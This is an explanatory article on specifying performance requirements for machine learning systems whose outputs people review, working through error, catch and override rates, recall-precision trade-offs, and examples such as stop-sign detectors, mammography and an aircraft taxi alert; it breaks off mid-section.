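# Defining performance requirements for machine learning systems that people review

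## What a performance requirement means when people check the output

A performance requirement for a machine learning system is a stated limit on a measured quantity, such as an error rate, together with the conditions under which the limit must hold. A machine learning model is software produced by training on examples instead of writing rules by hand. In many systems, the model's output has little or no effect until a person, the reviewer, has looked at it. For example, a radiologist reads the scan that the model marked as suspicious, or a lawyer goes through the documents it picked out of a company's archive. The reviewer may check the output, approve it, override it or take it only as advice. Having a reviewer changes what the requirement should limit, because the errors that matter to a patient or a court are those that remain after review, and these depend on the reviewer's work as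 well as on the model.

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with working out what a system must do and writing it down so that others can check it. Its use in machine learning is recent. In an early study, *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists. One, who had more than twenty years of experience, said that customers do not understand the performance measures. Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems*, collected 126 studies published up to July 2023 and found that specification was still among the most common difficulties. One recent method, from Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) in *From Failure to Alignment*, develops requirements for the data, the model and the whole system together by asking how the system might fail.

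In practice, teams may leave many requirements unwritten or undefined. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) studied 15 months of work on a model that sorts citizens' proposals by theme for Brazil's national participation platform. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from the project's records, but the team had written down only 38 of them in an issue or meeting note. Nobody had set a threshold for accepting the model. One participant had expected "a high hit rate" and admitted that the team never defined it. The team also planned to compare the predictions of a companion model for content moderation with the moderators' own decisions, but the moderators never sent any feedback. Because the study covers one project, which the lead researcher worked on, it is better evidence of how such gaps arise than of how common they are.

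### Why exact rules will not do

For conventional software, an engineer can often write a rule that settles every case. A bank's program must refuse any withdrawal larger than the balance, and a tester can check any withdrawal against that rule. The requirement "Return only images that contain stop signs" can't be made that explicit, because nobody can write out which arrangements of pixels make a stop sign in every light, at every angle and in every state of repair. If someone could, there would be no need to train a model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for arguing that a learned component is safe, uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and the explicit requirements they write. The training examples fill this gap, whether or not they match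 what people intended. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) says the model behaves as "a learned specification derived from data".

An engineer can still specify how often the model must be right, and in what circumstances. Berry (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the specification of such a system consists of the measures used to evaluate it, criteria for acceptable values of those measures, and the facts about its use that explain the criteria. When people check the output, those facts include how long a person needs to judge one item and how much material the model removes from their workload.

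Berry fits this account into an older formula by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, written D, S ⊢ R. R is what the people who commission the system want to happen in the world, for example that the system do as well as a human at returning the images with stop signs. S is the specification, which for a learned model means the measures and their thresholds. D is the set of assumptions about the world under which meeting S is enough to bring about R. For a learned model, whether the formula holds has to be settled by evidence rather than logic alone, since both the assumptions and the training data are about the world. A requirement therefore has to state its assumptions as well as its thresholds. A detector may reach its 95% threshold on the test images and still fail its purpose because the roads where it is used look different from those in the images, or because the reviewers have half the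 assumed time.

Berry acknowledges that this does not give a clear yes or no. If one measure just misses its threshold while the others beat theirs, Berry leaves the decision to engineering judgement. That is awkward for whoever must accept or reject a finished system, which is a good reason to rank the measures before any results are in.

### The measures

The model error rate, p, is the share of cases in which the model's own output is wrong. It is misleading when the model is looking for something rare. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees described a program that looks for faulty entries in a dataset where 10% of entries are faulty. A program that always answers "no fault" has an error rate of only 10%, but it finds none of the faulty entries.

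Search tasks therefore need two other measures. Recall is the share of relevant items that the model finds, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are relevant. Raising one usually lowers the other, because a model that flags more items finds more of the relevant ones but also raises more false alarms.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target items are in the input. Another interviewee described a model that picks out women between 20 and 40, who make up 15% of the population it searches. A precision of 60% is four times what picking at random would achieve there, even though it sounds mediocre.

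Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, 90% of the outputs it gives with 90% confidence should be right. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) includes calibration, accuracy, speed and cost among the things for which a specification should set measurable targets.

All of these describe the model. The reviewer needs measures too. The catch rate, q, is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, so a reviewer who spots an error and puts another error in its place has not caught it. The wrong-override rate, h, is the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The final error rate is the share of cases still wrong after review. When the reviewer looks at every case, it equals

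p(1 − q) + (1 − p)h.

Suppose a model assigns 1,000 insurance claims to categories and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000, corrects 70 of the errors and miscategorizes 18 claims that the model had right.

| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 952 | 48 | 1,000 |

Here p is 10%, q is 70% and h is 2%, so the final error rate is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 4.8%. The 2% wrong-override rate matters because it applies to nine times as many cases as the 70% catch rate. If it had been 8%, the reviewer would have made 72 correct claims wrong while correcting 70 wrong ones, and the insurer would have had fewer errors without the review.

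An error rate also counts all errors equally. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a model that misreads a 40 mph speed sign as 30 does less harm than one that misreads it as 70. When errors differ that much in harm, the dangerous kind needs a separate limit.

### The model, the reviewer and the two together

A requirement such as "the system shall be 95% accurate" can apply to the model, the reviewer or the pair. In the insurance example, the model is right in 90% of cases and the pair in 95.2%, so the system meets the requirement only if it applies to the pair. A requirement for the reviewer might instead set a minimum catch rate and a limit on wrong overrides.

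A model and its reviewers together can perform worse than the model alone. Lawyers use software to find the documents in an archive that are relevant to a lawsuit. Often a keyword search narrows the archive first, and people read what the software selects. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) estimates that the software alone needs a recall of perhaps 85% to 95% for the whole process to reach 70% to 80%, because the keyword search loses some relevant documents before the software runs and the readers wrongly discard others afterwards. People who review only what a model flagged can raise precision by discarding false alarms, but they cannot raise recall, because they never see the items the model missed. A buyer who wants 80% recall from the whole process therefore needs a contract that requires more than 80% from the software.

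An engineer setting the model's target also can't assume that reviewers will always catch the same share of its errors. Hawkins and colleagues ask that the model's safety requirements reflect both the reviewer's contribution and the known weaknesses of people in that role, such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves.

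### Four roles for the reviewer

What a requirement must contain depends on what happens to an output that nobody looks at. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish between a person who acts as a gate, whose contribution the process needs to yield a decision, and one who acts as a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Each of the four roles below is a gate, a switch, or has features of both.

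A reviewer who takes advice still makes the decision and treats the model's output as one consideration. Baum and Laux's example is a judge who receives a score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime and must then decide on parole. The score can help or harm only if it affects the judge's decision, so the model's error rate is a poor measure of how well an advisory system works. The requirement has to compare the decisions people make with the advice to those they make without it. Advice can make decisions worse, as risk scores sometimes did in experiments by Green and Chen that Baum and Laux cite.

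When a reviewer must approve each output, the review share (the fraction of all cases that a person must look at) is 100%, and the formula for the final error rate applies unchanged. The requirement needs values for q and h and a realistic time per case. If reviewers click "approve" without judging the output, q and h both fall towards zero and the final error rate moves back towards p, even though every output is recorded as approved by a human.

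Other systems let most outputs stand and refer only some cases to a person, usually those in which the model's confidence is low. The reviewer is a gate for the referred cases but does not see the rest, so the catch rate for those is zero. Such a system needs one limit on the error rate among the outputs that stand and another on the review share, so that reviewers can keep up with the referrals. It also depends heavily on calibration, because errors made with high confidence usually go unreviewed.

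The last role is to monitor a running system and intervene when something looks wrong. In a warehouse where robots pick goods on their own, for example, a safety operator does this by watching a dashboard. To catch an error, the operator must notice it without being asked about each case and act before it does harm. The requirement must state how much time the operator has, and only interventions within that time count towards the catch rate. Some functions leave no time to intervene. Baum and Laux observe that a car's emergency braking is over before a person could correct it, and that people can only adjust its settings beforehand.

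Approval and monitoring can look almost the same in a written description. On an older scale of automation that Baum and Laux discuss, the computer at one level acts if the person approves, and at the next it acts unless the person vetoes within a set time. If the reviewer is called away, work stops in the first system but continues unchecked in the second.

One person may hold several of these roles. The driver of a partly automated car, for example, is a gate for the choice of destination and a switch for the driving. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "user" and "overseer" as roles rather than individuals. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) offers a finer grid of three levels of authority by four kinds of interaction. That grid helps settle who is responsible for what, but the coarser division is usually enough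 for a performance requirement.

### Two stop-sign detectors

Berry's main example shows how much the evaluation of a model can depend on its use. Two detectors both pick out images that contain a stop sign. The first gathers pictures for training the second, and people check what it returns. The second runs in a self-driving car. An engineer could build both with the same algorithm and the same data, and their recall and precision would then be identical.

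Berry supposes that the first detector receives 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. It returns 400, and 190 of those show one. Recall is 190 out of 200, or 95%. Precision is 190 out of 400, or 47.5%, so more than half of the images it returns have no stop sign. But the people who vet the output look at 400 images instead of 1,000, which is 60% fewer. The detector reduces the number of images they review for each sign they find from five to about two.

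Low precision is only a nuisance in this use, because the vetters have time and can easily dismiss a false alarm. But the ten missed signs are among the 600 images that nobody opens, so even careful vetting cannot recover them. *Automating Requirements Traceability* (2018) describes the same asymmetry in linking software documents to one another, where rejecting a false link is much simpler and faster than discovering a missing one. Berry's test for the first detector is therefore that recall after vetting should be higher than people achieve by hand, and that vetting should take less time than searching by hand.

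The same performance would not be good enough for a self-driving car. Nobody has time to vet the output between the car recognizing a sign and having to brake, and a car that carried a person to do so would not be self-driving. Over the same 1,000 images, the car would miss 10 of 200 stop signs and brake for 210 that do not exist, compared with 190 real ones. Berry points out that drivers behind the car would not expect these stops and might run into it. For this use, both recall and precision must reach the human level.

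The detector's precision would be lower on the road than in the example because signs would be rarer. The detector wrongly flags 210 of the 800 images without a sign, about 26%. If only one image in a hundred contained a sign, instead of one in five, the same error rates would give a precision of about 3.5%. A precision figure for the car is therefore meaningful only if it comes with the base rate at which it must hold.

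The first detector's pass is also uncertain. Berry guesses that people score about 99% on both measures when recognising stop signs. If they kept that up through a long search, a detector with 95% recall would fail Berry's test even where people can vet its output. It passes only if people who search a large pile by hand find fewer than 95% of the signs.

### Human performance as a yardstick

Berry calls this standard humanly achievable recall. To measure it, several experts mark the same material separately and then agree on a common set of right answers, the gold set. Humanly achievable recall is the experts' average recall against the gold set, and humanly achievable precision is their average precision against it.

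A tool's recall is meaningful only when compared with the recall people achieve. In *Empirical Evaluation of Tools for Hairy Requirements Engineering Tasks*, Berry (2022) explains that a recall of 85% is good if people reach 70%, but not if they reach 100%. The comparison should use the tool's recall after vetting, which is 83% in that example because the vetters throw out a few true finds along with the false ones. For critical tasks that someone has to do anyway, Berry (2026) gives a rule in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision* that people should do the job by hand if experts average 85% and the tool falls clearly short of that.

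Berry's guess of 99% for stop signs can be roughly checked against a benchmark of German traffic signs, on which INI's *gtsrb results* reports 98.84% accuracy for people and 99.71% for the best listed program. The task there is to say which sign a picture shows, so the result supports Berry's figure for an attentive look at one picture but doesn't show how accurate people are by the thousandth.

That difference in conditions is a general problem with using expert performance as the standard. The tasks Berry has in mind are easy for people on a small scale but unmanageable on a large one, so experts who mark a modest sample may do better than they would on the real job, which makes the standard for the tool too strict. The gold set can also make the standard too lenient, because it leaves out whatever all the experts overlook and so makes both them and the tool look better than they are. Results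 also depend on how the experts settle their disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues report a case in which the same model's errors fell by 30%, in relative terms, when three retinal specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

Human performance is least useful as a benchmark where people do the task badly. In some searches of software documents, experts working by hand have found only about a third of the relevant items. A tool with 40% recall would beat them and still miss most of those items. That improvement may be welcome in a low-stakes job, but it would not make the tool good enough for the safety analysis of an aircraft. Hawkins and colleagues treat the performance of an existing system as only one source for the level of acceptable risk, alongside safety standards and the judgement of people who know the setting, and they allow the threshold to be above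 or below current performance. Human performance can show whether a model is worth using at all, but the limit on errors remaining after review has to be based on the harm those errors would do.

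## Setting the error limit for the whole system and the model's share of it

Someone who knows the setting first has to describe what happens when an error gets past review, how bad it is, and how often people could accept it. This gives a tolerable error rate for the whole system. An engineer needs this rate to work out how accurate the model must be, given what the reviewers can realistically contribute.

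Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into two steps. The engineer first gives the learned component its share of the system's safety requirements, in terms that would apply to any technology. In their example, when a self-driving car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing and locate them correctly. The engineer then turns this into a requirement that can be measured on the model. For example, the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.

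The model's share of the system's error limit depends on any human check of its output. For a model that screens for cancer, Hawkins and colleagues therefore want a record of how much an independent clinician scrutinises the output. If a hospital later drops this scrutiny to save time, it removes part of the basis for the model's target.

### From the model's errors to the final errors

The final error rate adds up two separate groups of cases: the model's errors that the reviewer fails to correct, p(1 − q), and the correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, (1 − p)h:

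final error rate = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)h.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies an equation of this form to breast screening, where a machine marks suspicious areas on X-ray images and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient. The paper applies it only to patients who have cancer, so every error is a missed cancer. Estimating how often healthy patients are recalled by mistake requires a second calculation of the same kind.

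Suppose a model gets 5% of 1,000 cases wrong, or 50 errors. Its reviewer corrects half of those errors but also changes 3% of the 950 correct outputs to wrong ones. This leaves 25 of the model's errors and adds 28.5 new ones on average. The total is 53.5 errors, compared with 50 for the model alone, so the review slightly increases the number of errors.

Review reduces errors only if it removes more than it adds:

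pq > (1 − p)h.

This reviewer corrects as many errors as they introduce when the model's error rate is about 5.7%. Their review would therefore lower the final error rate to 7.7% if the model were wrong in 10% of cases, but would raise it above the model's own rate if the model were wrong in 5%.

To find the model's share, the engineer solves the formula for p. If F is the tolerable final error rate, then

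p ≤ (F − h) / (1 − q − h).

Suppose an insurer can tolerate 30 wrongly categorized claims in 1,000, and its reviewers wrongly override 2% of the model's correct outputs. The model's error limit then depends on how many of its errors the reviewers catch.

| Catch rate (q) | Highest model error rate that keeps the final rate at 3% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 1.3% |

In the last two rows, the model has to be more accurate than the system as a whole, which is a sign that the review adds more errors than it corrects. A model with an error rate of 2.1% would meet the 3% limit without review, and the review would raise the system's error rate to 3%. The insurer would do better to reduce the wrong overrides first, or to drop the review if it serves no other purpose.

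The formula also implies that even a perfect model would leave a final error rate of h, because the reviewer would still wrongly override some of its correct outputs. Strigini and colleagues point out that improving the machine can't reduce the error rate below h unless the reviewer's skills change too. For example, an insurer whose reviewers wrongly override 2% of correct outputs can't reach a final error rate of 1% by buying a better model.

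When errors differ in harm, review can be worthwhile even if it adds more errors than it removes. In the case with 53.5 errors, review removed 25 errors and added 28.5, so it reduces total harm if the average error removed is more than 1.14 times as harmful as the average error added. Reviewers who reliably catch a few disastrous errors may be worth having even if they add many small ones, but the requirement then needs a separate catch rate for disastrous errors.

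### Choosing the comparison

If people sorting the same 1,000 cases without a model would get 80 wrong, the pair with 53.5 errors makes fewer errors than people alone but more than the model alone. A requirement that the system "improve accuracy" therefore needs a stated baseline.

Where a person has to make the decision anyway, comparing the person and model together with the person alone shows whether the model is worth introducing. Comparing the pair with the model alone shows whether the review improves accuracy. The strictest comparison is with the better of the two alone, and it suits an organization that is free to use the person, the model or both.

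*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The meta-analysis compared these using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

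When people alone beat the AI alone, the two together did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People scored 81% alone at recognising birds and 90% with the AI. They scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI, 4 points below the AI alone. People who are good at a task may also be better at telling when to trust the AI, which could explain the difference, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

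The findings are relevant to reviewers because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. The losses were also clearest when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as they usually do when checking a classification. However, results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular system.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract their data. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the results came from experiments that also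 tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Humans audited the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so its evidence lags behind the newest models.

Both analyses leave open whether reviewers would do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the human–AI pair tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). With explanations but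 no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them might explain the gap. Still, a catch rate measured on newcomers who get no feedback may underestimate the rate for reviewers who do.

Human performance alone can also set the standard for particular conditions. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) required in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change to an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the model's either. They showed about 2,000 people images altered by frost, blur, noise and other effects, and measured how strong each effect could become before people performed worse. The model's accuracy must not drop within that range. This is stricter than requiring the model to match people's average score, because a model could match the average while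 failing in frost if it did well enough in good light.

Accuracy comparisons also leave out how much work the reviewers do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points, one needed 39.2% human review to reach a reliability target of 76% and the other needed 29.6%.

### Reasons to keep a reviewer who does not improve accuracy

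An organization may need a reviewer even if the model would make fewer errors alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that several legal regimes rely on human oversight as a safeguard. For instance, EU data protection law provides for human intervention in automated decisions, and an Indian court judgment on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, relies on people to handle exceptions.

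One reason for such rules is accountability. The same work describes a condition called tracing, under which a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood and could influence it. A reviewer who has five seconds per case and no authority to overrule the model does not meet this condition, even if their name is on every decision. Another reason is appeals. Someone whose insurance claim was refused may have facts that were never in the file, and needs a person who can consider them and change the outcome.

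Reviewers may also be needed for cases unlike any the model has seen, such as claims after a new kind of flood. The model may get most of these cases wrong, yet they may be too rare to affect its average error rate in testing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes handing cases over to a person and detecting errors among the ways oversight can reduce harm, both less demanding than synergy. Detecting errors reduces harm only if the errors are detectable, the person can identify them and the available intervention works.

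Each purpose needs its own requirement. For appeals, it might be the time it takes to reach someone with the power to change a decision. For unfamiliar cases, it might be a catch rate measured on a set of such cases. The requirement should also limit how much accuracy the organization gives up. In the case with 1,000 outputs, routine review adds 3.5 errors. If the person is there mainly for appeals and exceptions, the organization can avoid much of this increase by having them review only those.

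### A derivation for an aircraft alert

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive a neural network's miss rate from a limit on harm. The work comes from NASA's Ames Research Center and concerns a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The network looks for the sign in each image from a forward-facing camera, and further software decides whether to raise the alert. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

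The pilot is the primary safety barrier. Pilots look for the signs themselves and slow down, and the alert is there in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore classes a failure of the alert as "minor", meaning it slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload. US aviation guidance allows failures of this severity with a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour, or about one in a thousand hours.

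The alert can fail for several reasons, including hardware faults, so the learned component gets only part of this allowance. An earlier assessment of the same system set a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for failures caused by missed signs. Pai halves this to allow for an average of two signs per four-hour flight, which gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one failure in 5,000.

The network has 12 images in which to find the sign. This number depends on the aircraft's top taxiing speed (30 knots), its braking, the distance at which detection must begin (85 metres) and the pilot's reaction time (3 seconds). The aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network. A slower pilot would leave fewer images, so the pilot's reaction time affects what the network has to achieve.

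The software confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the system fails if the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability m, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when m is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, which brings the probability of failure down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Missing one image in ten is acceptable because the network has twelve chances and needs only six.

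A threshold below six would let the network miss more images, but false detections would also trigger the alert more easily. Pai does not yet include false alarms and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

Testers then need enough data to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 12.4%. Pai allows a sampling error of half the gap, ε = 0.012, and a probability of δ = 0.001 that the error is larger. Under a general bound, n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), testers need at least 26,393 independent samples. The bound is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of the data, and other methods may need fewer samples.

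The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Consecutive images of the same sign look much alike, so a network that misses a dirty sign once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, a network could miss one sign in ten in all 12 images and detect the others every time. Its miss rate per image would still be 10%, but it would fail on one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit per sign. Pai accepts the assumption for setting the requirements but not for checking them, which requires realistic image sequences. Testers therefore need to check both the limit per sign and the limit per image. By a standard statistical calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit per sign would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure.

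The calculation reflects the pilot's contribution only in the rating "minor" and does not use the pilot's catch rate. If crews stopped looking for signs because they trusted the alert, a missed sign would be more serious, and all the limits based on the rating would have to be stricter.

### When the model and the reviewer make the same mistakes

Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so the reviewer may be least reliable where the model fails. For example, fog can hide a runway sign from both the camera and the pilot.

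Suppose a person and a model search separately, and each misses 20% of the items. If their misses were independent, 4% of the items would be missed by both. But suppose half the items are easy and neither ever misses them, while each misses 40% of the difficult half. If their misses are independent within that half, both miss 16% of it, or 8% of all items, twice as many as before. Strigini and colleagues express this difference as a covariance, which they add to the product of the two miss rates. The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both, and negative when the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

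The formula for the final error rate doesn't assume independence, because q refers only to the cases the model gets wrong. Using the reviewer's general accuracy as the value for q introduces that assumption.

In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) show how large the resulting mistake can be. They gave 20 readers the X-ray images of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, along with marks from a detection program. They chose the images so that the program failed on 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong places or nothing. Another 19 readers saw the same images without the program's marks. The table gives the share of decisions in which readers correctly recalled the patient.

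| What the program did | Readers without the marks | Readers with the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other places | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 46% | 21% |

Readers who never saw the program's marks recalled 90% of the cancers that the program found, but only about 57% of those it missed. The program could not have influenced these readers, so the gap comes from some cancers being harder for both the program and the readers to detect. Readers who did see the marks recalled about 39% of the missed cancers. An engineer who assumed that readers would catch 90% of the cancers the program missed would therefore have greatly overestimated their catch rate.

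The further drop from 57% to 39% suggests that the program's failure to mark the cancers misled some readers, even though they were told to look at the images first. The evidence for this is weaker, because Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers also knew the program from an earlier trial in which it had missed far fewer cancers. But the difference remained when the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the images.

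Even good advice can lead to worse decisions when it rests on information the person already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. For example, a doctor who has read a test result may count it twice if the AI's recommendation rests on the same result. When the overlap is small, advice helps despite this mistake. When it is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a more capable AI improves them. When it is large, having the person decide with the AI's advice is never the best option. The person should decide alone if the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone if it is strong.

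The model is theoretical, but it gives anyone who adds a reviewer a practical reason to ask what information that person will have that the machine learning model lacks. A claims reviewer who has only the form that the machine learning model used is more likely to repeat its mistakes than one who can also phone the customer.

### Why the catch rate changes when the model does

The formula can fail to predict the effect of a better model if we measure q and h only once, as an example from Strigini and colleagues shows. The numbers are invented but realistic in scale. In the example, 90% of cancers are easy and 10% are difficult. The machine misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. When the machine misses a cancer, the reader still recalls the patient in 82% of easy cases but only 10% of difficult ones. When the machine marks the cancer, the reader recalls the patient in 86%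 of easy cases and 60% of difficult ones.

Developers can make the machine miss a tenth as many of either the easy cancers or the difficult ones. The first and third columns below give the share of all cancers missed.

| Version of the machine | Missed by the machine | Reader's catch rate | Missed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 54% | 18.9% |
| Better on easy cancers | 4.7% | 20% | 18.7% |
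| Better on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 78% | 17.1% |

The machine that is better on easy cancers has the lowest error rate of the three on its own, but it barely changes the final result because readers already caught most of the easy cancers that the machine missed. The cancers it still misses are mainly difficult ones, which readers rarely catch, so the catch rate falls from 54% to 20% even though readers handle each kind of case exactly as before. An engineer who kept the old values of q and h would have predicted a final miss rate of 17.2% for this machine instead of 18.7%.

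In this example, about 19 of every 100 cancers are missed, and the machine had correctly marked about 14 of those 19. Even a perfect machine would reduce the final miss rate only to 16.6%, so training the readers might reduce it more than further work on the machine would.

The remedy is to divide the cases into classes of similar difficulty, estimate p, q and h for each, and weight the results by how common each class is in actual use. The weights matter because test sets often contain a larger share of difficult cases. If 20% of the cancers in this example were difficult instead of 10%, the final miss rate with the original machine would be 23.5% instead of 18.9%. However, good classes are hard to find, and if a class mixes easy and difficult cases, its estimates will be distorted in the same way.

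Dividing the cases into classes does not help if reviewers change how they work. They may check less carefully once they notice that the model is usually right, which would lower q within every class. Strigini and colleagues expect this to matter less when errors are so rare that readers can't notice an improvement, and they trust their equation only for small changes to the machine. After a large improvement, the engineer needs to measure q and h again. Until the new measurements are available, it is safer to set the model's limit using a catch rate well below the one measured with the old model.

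## Systems in which a person checks everything the model flags

Lawyers, radiologists, insurers looking for fraud and engineers looking for defects often check only the items that a model flags. They can discard false alarms but can't find what the model missed. False alarms and misses therefore need separate limits, and the limit on false alarms can be very loose. Berry shows that a precision of 50%, or even 5%, can be the right requirement.

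### How much is left to check

Precision alone does not determine how much work a tool leaves for people. Berry derives the amount from the definitions of the measures. There are two ways to calculate how many relevant items a tool finds: multiply the number of items it flags by its precision, or multiply the number of relevant items in the input by its recall. Since the number of relevant items in the input is the base rate times the size of the input,

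precision × items flagged = recall × base rate × items in the input.

Dividing both sides by the precision and by the size of the input gives the share of the input that people must vet:

review share = base rate × recall ÷ precision.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 items are relevant, a base rate of 10%. A broad tool with 100% recall and 50% precision flags 2,000 items, or 20% of the input. A narrow tool with 90% recall and 70% precision flags about 1,286, or 12.9%. With the broad tool, people check 714 more items and find 100 more relevant ones, which is about seven checks for each additional relevant item. To find the same 100 after using the narrow tool, they would have to search the 8,714 items it didn't flag, or about 87 for each relevant item.

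If recall is 100%, the lowest acceptable precision is the base rate divided by the largest share of the input that people are willing to vet, so precision can be lower when the target is rarer.

| Largest share people will vet | Base rate 20% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | impossible | 100% | 50% | 10% |

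Berry checks the formula against an earlier evaluation of tools that link software documents to one another. In a dataset of 931 possible links, of which 41 were real, one method found all 41 with a precision of 10.1% and left 43% of the possible links to vet. In a dataset of 51,700 possible links, the same method found 97% of the real ones with a precision of 1.5% and again left 43% to vet. That is less than half the work of a manual search, but still about 22,000 links. Because a percentage can obscure a heavy workload, the requirement should also state the limit as a number of items or hours.

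The formula can also rule out a tool. The developers of another linking tool had dismissed an algorithm with 100% recall because its precision was 2%. Berry calculates that people would have to vet 35% of the input even at the lowest base rate reported for such tasks, and concludes that the algorithm is probably not worth reconsidering.

### Why the F1 score picks the wrong tool

Developers often choose between tools by their F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision:

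F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The broad tool has an F1 score of 66.7% and the narrow tool 78.8%, so the narrow tool ranks higher on F1 even though it misses a tenth of the relevant items. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) advise against using F1 as the only measure because it does not show the trade-off between recall and precision.

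The same thing happens with real tools. Berry re-examines a 2024 comparison of methods for classifying software requirements, in which the method with the best F1 had an average recall of 79%. ChatGPT had a recall of 90% and a precision of 58%. Berry guesses that the base rate is 10%, in which case people using ChatGPT would have to vet only 15% of the input.

A weighted F score can give recall more importance:

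Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall).

Berry suggests setting β to the vetting speed-up divided by the base rate. The vetting speed-up is the time it takes to judge an item in the raw input divided by the time it takes to judge one in the tool's output. It is usually above 1 because a tool can present the evidence conveniently, for example by showing both ends of a proposed link side by side. At a base rate of 10%, someone searching by hand examines ten items on average to find a relevant one, so β is 10 if there is no speed-up. If people judge items twice as fast in the output, β rises to 20, and vetting an output that contains 20% of the input takes 10% as long as a full manual search.

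Berry also suspects that squaring β gives recall too much weight, and proposes using plain β instead. The scores below show the difference for a useless tool that flags the whole input, assuming a base rate of 10% and no speed-up.

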